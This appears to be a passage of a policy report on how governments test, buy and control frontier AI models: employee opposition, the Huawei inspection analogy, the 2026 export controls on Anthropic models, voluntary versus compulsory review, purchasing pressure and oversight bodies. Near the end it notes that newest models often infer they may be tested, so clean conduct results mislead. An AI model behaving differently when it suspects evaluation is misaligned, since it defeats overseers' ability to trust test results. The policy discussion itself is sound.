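Executives who want to work with the military also have to persuade their employees. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In the spring of 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its promise on weapons. Their options included asking to meet management and, if that failed, striking.

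Employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it in the dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites a brief in which 38 people at major AI companies argued that punishing Anthropic would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. OpenAI and Google staff also filed a brief in Washington, in a personal capacity.

Signatures show how strongly some people feel but not how many agree. Surveys suggest milder opposition, though the best ones are old. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, 58% strongly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. The Georgetown centre CSET surveyed 160 American AI professionals around the same time, and only about a quarter viewed working with the Pentagon negatively.

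If these attitudes have lasted, most employees would accept work on protecting networks or testing models, and most resistance would be to weapons, one of the two uses Anthropic refused. An agency that wants their help can gain a good deal by keeping defensive projects visibly separate from weapons projects. That will be difficult for the NSA, which could use the same model for both.

### Inspecting a supplier that nobody trusted

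British telephone networks once relied on equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer that Britain trusted much less than the Pentagon trusts Anthropic. Officials feared that Beijing could exploit the equipment to spy or to cut off phone service. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearances examined its products and their source code, the human-readable form of the software.

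Huawei owned the centre and paid its staff. After a parliamentary committee objected in 2013 that the company was in effect policing itself, GCHQ took the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff. In 2014 the government set up an oversight board chaired by a GCHQ official, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chairman. Auditors checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and the board published its findings.

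In 2019 the board reported that inspectors had found serious and systematic defects in Huawei's engineering. One product contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. A programmer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily overlook the others. The National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber defence, didn't think the Chinese state had caused the defects. But such defects are dangerous even when they are accidental, because any capable attacker can exploit them.

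The inspectors could not be sure that the source code they read was the code used to produce the program running on the telephone network. To check, an inspector compiles the source code, which turns it into a program, and compares the result with the one in use. Huawei's process for compiling code was so untidy that the centre couldn't do this reliably across its products. The centre might have approved clean code while the network ran something else. The inspectors also couldn't predict from any inspection what Huawei would do if Beijing gave it an order.

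In 2018 the board overseeing Britain's inspections of Huawei equipment said it could give only limited assurance that the risks were under control. In July 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027, although the inspectors had not found a backdoor. It did so because new American sanctions were going to cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and officials doubted that they could vouch for the redesigned equipment.

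Part of the inspectors' problem would be much easier to solve for an AI model. A model's weights are stored in files, and anybody who has a file can calculate a short digital fingerprint, which changes if a single number in the file does. The Pentagon could therefore confirm that the model it runs is the one it tested. This doesn't work for a model on the developer's servers, where the customer can't see what is running. Understanding a model is also much harder than understanding Huawei's code, because nobody can find a hidden refusal by reading billions of numbers.

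### Safeguards that don't depend on goodwill

The military's arrangement with Anthropic already had good protection against a vendor that changes its mind. The military held a fixed copy of the model, ran its own tests before approving a new one, and did not share its prompts with Anthropic. A second supplier adds further protection if the military has rehearsed the switch. These measures work even if the military is right to distrust Anthropic.

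Developers also need protection against an agency using its access for something other than testing. An agreement can limit the agency to testing the model it has been lent, name the team that may use it, and require the agency to delete it afterwards. The developer can't inspect the records of a classified test, but an inspector with security clearance from outside the testing team could, and could report any breach without revealing the test questions. The example of the Huawei centre suggests that this inspector should be free to publish unwelcome conclusions.

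Deadlines helped settle the conflict between hackers and software makers, and they can also help when AI developers report software flaws to an agency. An AI developer that reports a flaw could set a date on which it will tell the software's maker directly. The agency would then know it couldn't keep the flaw for its own use indefinitely, and the developer wouldn't have to guess what the board had decided.

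Courts offer some protection too. Anthropic got temporary relief in California 17 days after suing, but it waited more than six months for a ruling in Washington, and then it lost. A contract can deal with some disputes sooner. It could specify who decides on an emergency exception and how quickly, so that nobody has to negotiate by telephone during an attack. In March 2026, a quarrel over one use of a model led to stop-work orders that interrupted work neither side objected to. A contract could keep uncontested work, such as nuclear tests and warnings about flaws, going while the parties argue about weapons.

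## Should cooperation stay voluntary, and who should lead it?

A contract protects an AI developer only when the government acts as its customer. On 12 June 2026 the US government acted as a regulator instead, and Anthropic had to withdraw its newest models. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which explicitly does not create a compulsory licence for AI models.

### The June letter to Anthropic

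In the letter, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export even within the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign.

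The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic said that officials were worried about reported jailbreaks, but that the weaknesses were minor and also present in other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the likely legal basis. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but never one this broad. The law also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court, so Anthropic would have had trouble fighting the letter.

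Commerce later allowed Anthropic to supply the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people.

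OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 publicly on 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described this to users as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls this a "de facto licensing system". The label fits Anthropic's case, since the letter required a licence. OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the government. Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations at first may be a third case, though it isn't clear whether the government wanted that limit. The think tank concedes that the action over Mythos may have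 been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but its main objection is that outsiders couldn't tell whether the action was legitimate.

### Voluntary, compulsory or neither

The best argument for voluntary cooperation is speed. The EU proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could first enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. The US Senate is struggling to pass a long renewal of even a popular law on sharing threat reports. By contrast, CAISI completed dozens of evaluations under agreements that required no new law, and it could renegotiate them when its priorities changed. The vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

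Voluntary cooperation may also make companies more candid. Developers have let testers use models with the safeguards off, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses in encryption that it might not otherwise have heard about. A company that expected a fine or a ban would probably have its lawyers review every report before sharing it.

Those who want a law reply that a voluntary system can't "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) puts it. A company that cooperates today may stop when a rival gets ahead. The article argues for starting with hacking, which is fairly easy to test because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. The executive order already tells the agencies to build the test, so only the obligation is missing. But testing is harder than this suggests, because a legal threshold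 also has to fix the number of attempts and the computing power allowed, and both affect the result.

The Center for American Progress also wants a law, but to restrain the president. The law would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the decision. These limits would apply whichever legal power the president used, whereas a law that only added a new testing scheme would leave the Commerce Department free to send another secret letter.

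Both companies affected in June have accepted some compulsory oversight. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI wants compulsory federal tests of the most capable models before release but doesn't want regulators to decide whether a company may release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published its plan in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan.

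Under OpenAI's position, a compulsory test could show that a model can break into power companies, and the testing law would still give officials no authority to stop its developer from releasing it. They would be tempted to use an export letter instead. Anthropic's version would give the government that authority, but a hostile administration could abuse it.

Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours light regulation, distrusts any gatekeeper. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), he welcomed the executive order's rejection of licensing but warned that a review with secret benchmarks could "grow teeth later". A future administration might use it to pressure developers over lawful speech, involve them in surveillance or hold back tools that defenders need. A slow review would also protect large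 companies, which can afford to wait and hire lawyers, from smaller rivals.

Stout made this prediction on 2 June, and the events of the next four weeks bore out much of it. His other argument, that models improve gradually at finding flaws and so no single release justifies a special review, has held up less well. Mythos Preview clearly outperformed earlier models, both in Mozilla's work on Firefox and in UK AISI's tests. Among his historical examples, the Clipper chip is a weak example of a bottleneck, since it failed because hardly anyone bought it. The export rules on encryption are a better one. Until around 2000, they led American companies to sell weaker products abroad.

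### How purchasing turns a request into a requirement

The government can put pressure on developers without requiring licences or sending secret letters. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that it can do so through its purchasing. The government is the largest buyer, writes the purchasing rules and decides who may compete, and no ordinary customer does all three.

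An agency can make the voluntary review a minimum condition and reject any bid whose model hasn't been through it, or it can give reviewed models an advantage. For example, it might score bids out of 100 and award five points for taking part in the review. A company that stayed out would then have to beat rivals that took part by more than five points on everything else. The company would still be free to stay out, but doing so could lose it sales. Tillipman expects that an advantage of this kind would later become a minimum condition.

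The US government has used its purchasing to set standards for vendors before. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to sell a separate version to the government, so other customers got the accessible product too. FedRAMP, which sets security standards for cloud services, began as guidance to agencies, became a practical condition of selling to them, and was later written into law.

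An AI developer that has never signed a federal contract may still have to follow federal terms. After the White House budget office issued guidance on a 2025 order against "woke AI", the Energy Department wrote a clause that makes compliance "material" to a contractor's eligibility for payment and binds subcontractors at every level. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance can be sued for fraud, so it has good reason to demand written promises from whoever supplies its model.

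Agencies would find the review convenient, because few of them can test a frontier model themselves. In March, CAISI agreed to help evaluate AI for USAi, a platform that federal agencies use to try out and adopt models. Officials would also like to be able to point to a government test if a model they bought later caused a disaster. But crossing the hacking threshold means that a model is dangerous, and buyers could easily mistake the label for a sign that the government considers it safe.

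Tillipman's argument is a forecast, though a well-supported one. Purchasing rules can take a long time to become firm requirements. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors (CMMC) grew out of a 2010 executive order, and companies narrowed it and delayed it for years. Companies had also shortened the AI review before it began. An earlier draft of Executive Order 14409 gave the government 90 days with a model, and the final version gave it 30. Purchasing pressure also has little effect on a developer that doesn't want federal business, directly or through its customers.

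### What could each system do about a refusal?

RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares the options, drawing on seven existing American security programmes and interviews with experts. Its four models are designed to protect developers from theft and tampering, but testing raises much the same question of enforcement. The last column of the table below shows how each model would apply to a developer that does not want to take part.

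| Model | Who leads | What makes companies comply | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A stronger version of CAISI, created by law | Inspections, fines and suspensions | The regulator can fine it or halt its work |
| Authorisation for federal use | The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP | Access to federal contracts | It loses federal customers |
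| Industry certification | A new consortium | Reputation | It never joins |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | The market, and the value of the help | It goes without the help |

Only the first model can compel a developer to do anything, and even there the fines might not be enough. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a critical violation could cost $10 million plus $5 million for each further day, capped at perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue would reach the $200 million cap after 38 days. The fine would then stop growing even if the company still refused to comply, and a company that expected to win the market by releasing first might think it worth paying. The power to suspend training or release is therefore much more important than the fines.

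Even a law would bind only people and companies within its jurisdiction. Just Security lists a laboratory controlled by a foreign adversary among those that a voluntary system can't bind, but American inspectors would have no authority over a laboratory in Beijing either. Congress could forbid American companies to host a Chinese model, but attackers could still download the weights.

Mitch and colleagues would require protection equal to SL5, RAND's highest security level, before the federal government authorises a model to handle secret or top-secret data. No developer has shown that it has reached SL5, and the Pentagon already uses several companies' models in classified systems. Enforcing the rule now would require the Pentagon to stop using those models, so officials would probably exempt nearly every developer.

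An industry consortium would know the technology best and could update its rules quickly. Developers that joined would agree to accept audits and the consortium's decisions, and the consortium could publicly expel those that broke the rules. But Mitch and colleagues found that the industry bodies they studied, including the one that sets standards for the electricity grid, still relied on powers that came from government. INPO, the nuclear operators' inspection body, also relied on a regulator's backing.

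In RAND's comparison, self-regulation scored lowest for security and best for avoiding burdens on industry. It works well for things developers already want, such as intelligence about spies. A reckless developer might accept that intelligence but decline to let anyone test its models.

### Who should be in charge?

Either a civilian body or an intelligence agency could lead the system, whether it is voluntary or compulsory. At present the NSA director decides which models are "covered", even though participation is voluntary. Tillipman points out that the order does not require the developer to request this decision, so the NSA could in principle label a model "covered" even if its developer never volunteered.

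The NSA has the best claim to judge AI models' hacking ability. It knows what foreign intelligence services can already do, so it can tell whether a model would add anything to that. It knows much less about biology, and its secrecy makes its mistakes hard to find. It also has an interest in the result, because a model that finds software flaws is useful for spying. And it belongs to the Defense Department, which has spent most of 2026 in court against Anthropic.

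CAISI is part of NIST, which has long written public standards, and it already has testing agreements with the main American developers. Tillipman would give it the leading role, but acknowledges that it lacks money and a basis in law. It is also easy to overrule. White House officials stopped its public reports within days of the executive order, and it belongs to the same Commerce Department that sent the June letter. Giving CAISI the lead instead of the NSA would make the standards more public but wouldn't by itself protect developers from political pressure. Under RAND's first model, major decisions would go to a Senate-confirmed board of five. That would help somewhat, though the president would still nominate the members.

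The Frontier Model Forum could lead an industry scheme. Mitch and colleagues consider it a foundation to build on, because no industry body yet has the staff to oversee frontier developers. Its founders also compete with each other, and they would be writing rules for companies outside the Forum.

Private assessors could do much of the testing under any of these leaders. FedRAMP uses accredited firms to inspect cloud services, and the cloud company chooses the firm. Using private firms spares the government from hiring hundreds of specialists, but a firm that gives its customers failing assessments may lose their business. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Arthur Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect the auditors of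 public companies. Assessors of frontier AI would need similar supervision, and some would need security clearances.

Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish the method and what each result means, accredited assessors run most of the tests, and the NSA add a confidential annex on threats. No single institution would then hold every unreleased model, though each assessor would be another place from which somebody could steal one. This arrangement is better than the present one for tests whose results companies and buyers rely on. The NSA would still have to run some tests itself, because it can't let a private firm see the most alarming results.

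### The September accord

The administration has kept to the voluntary approach since June but has added public promises and dates. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Later accounts list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

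Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has 120 days from then, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control over models. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

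On 3 December the six companies agreed to dates for their promises, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
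| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a board committee of independent directors to check that it is complying |

Oddly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they would presumably check. The standards are also internal, so one company's may be easier to meet than another's. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Even so, outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor and has a board committee, which is more than the earlier promises allowed.

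Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but that gives no one a way to enforce it. The task force's reporting system may test the accord sooner. It is supposed to give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents, and the task force's leaders have said they won't tolerate "delayed notification". Emil Michael, who is building the system, also led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Anthropic would therefore be reporting its faults to an official whose department has excluded it from contracts, citing the risk of faults.

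### Europe and Britain

The EU imposes legal duties on AI developers but doesn't require them to get a licence before releasing a model. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. It must also test the model for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate the model itself and order the company to withdraw it from the EU market. The Commission can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

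In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the AI Act. Meta still has those duties and must now show in some other way that it meets them. If it had declined to sign the White House accord, it would have faced no consequences. But the Commission's power is limited to the EU market, which a company can avoid by not selling there. The Commission also has no intelligence service like the NSA, and the AI Act leaves national security to the member states.

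Britain relies on expertise instead of legal power. UK AISI can't compel a company to hand over a model. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but no such law is in force. Developers have mostly cooperated anyway, because UK AISI finds faults that they want to fix. Anthropic's decision to release Mythos 5.1 without British testing brought it some bad publicity but no other consequences.

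### Where the disagreement lies

Whether cooperation should stay voluntary depends largely on how likely a leading developer is to refuse. None of the large American developers has publicly refused to let CAISI test a model, which supports the voluntary approach. But they have given up little by cooperating so far. Government access has mostly overlapped with a company's own preparations, and the longest public delay to an OpenAI launch at the government's request was the 12 days for GPT-5.6. Nobody knows what a company would do if testers asked it to hold back its best model for six months while a rival was about to release one.

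People also disagree about whether a law would restrain a president or merely give him another tool. The June controls are strong evidence that a president who is worried enough will act without an AI law, so if no law grants a power to block models, he may in practice use an unwritten one. Court review would need to be fast to matter. When Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's blacklisting, it won temporary relief in California after 17 days, and the June controls lasted only 18. A law could instead make any restriction expire after, for example, 30 days unless a judge who had seen the government's reasons extended it.

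The quality of the tests affects how much power they can justify. If tests show that a model can break into networks, that is a good reason to delay its release briefly while defenders patch their systems. A poor result on a test of the model's conduct might also justify a delay. But a clean result on such a test is a much weaker reason to tell the public that a model is safe, because the newest models often infer that they may be in a test. A compulsory system that issued certificates could do harm if buyers relied on them too much.

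The effect of compulsion on candour is the hardest to judge, because nobody has tried it with frontier AI. Aviation suggests that candour depends on who receives the reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, asked pilots to report their own mistakes, but few trusted it. The next year NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports and removing the names, while the regulator agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots reported promptly. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in more than a million reports, even though flying is one of the most tightly regulated activities in the country. Michael's reporting system could divide the roles in the same way, with NIST receiving the reports and another agency deciding on penalties. With so few developers, it would be harder to hide who had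 sent a report, but a company would at least know that the official reading it couldn't cancel its contracts.
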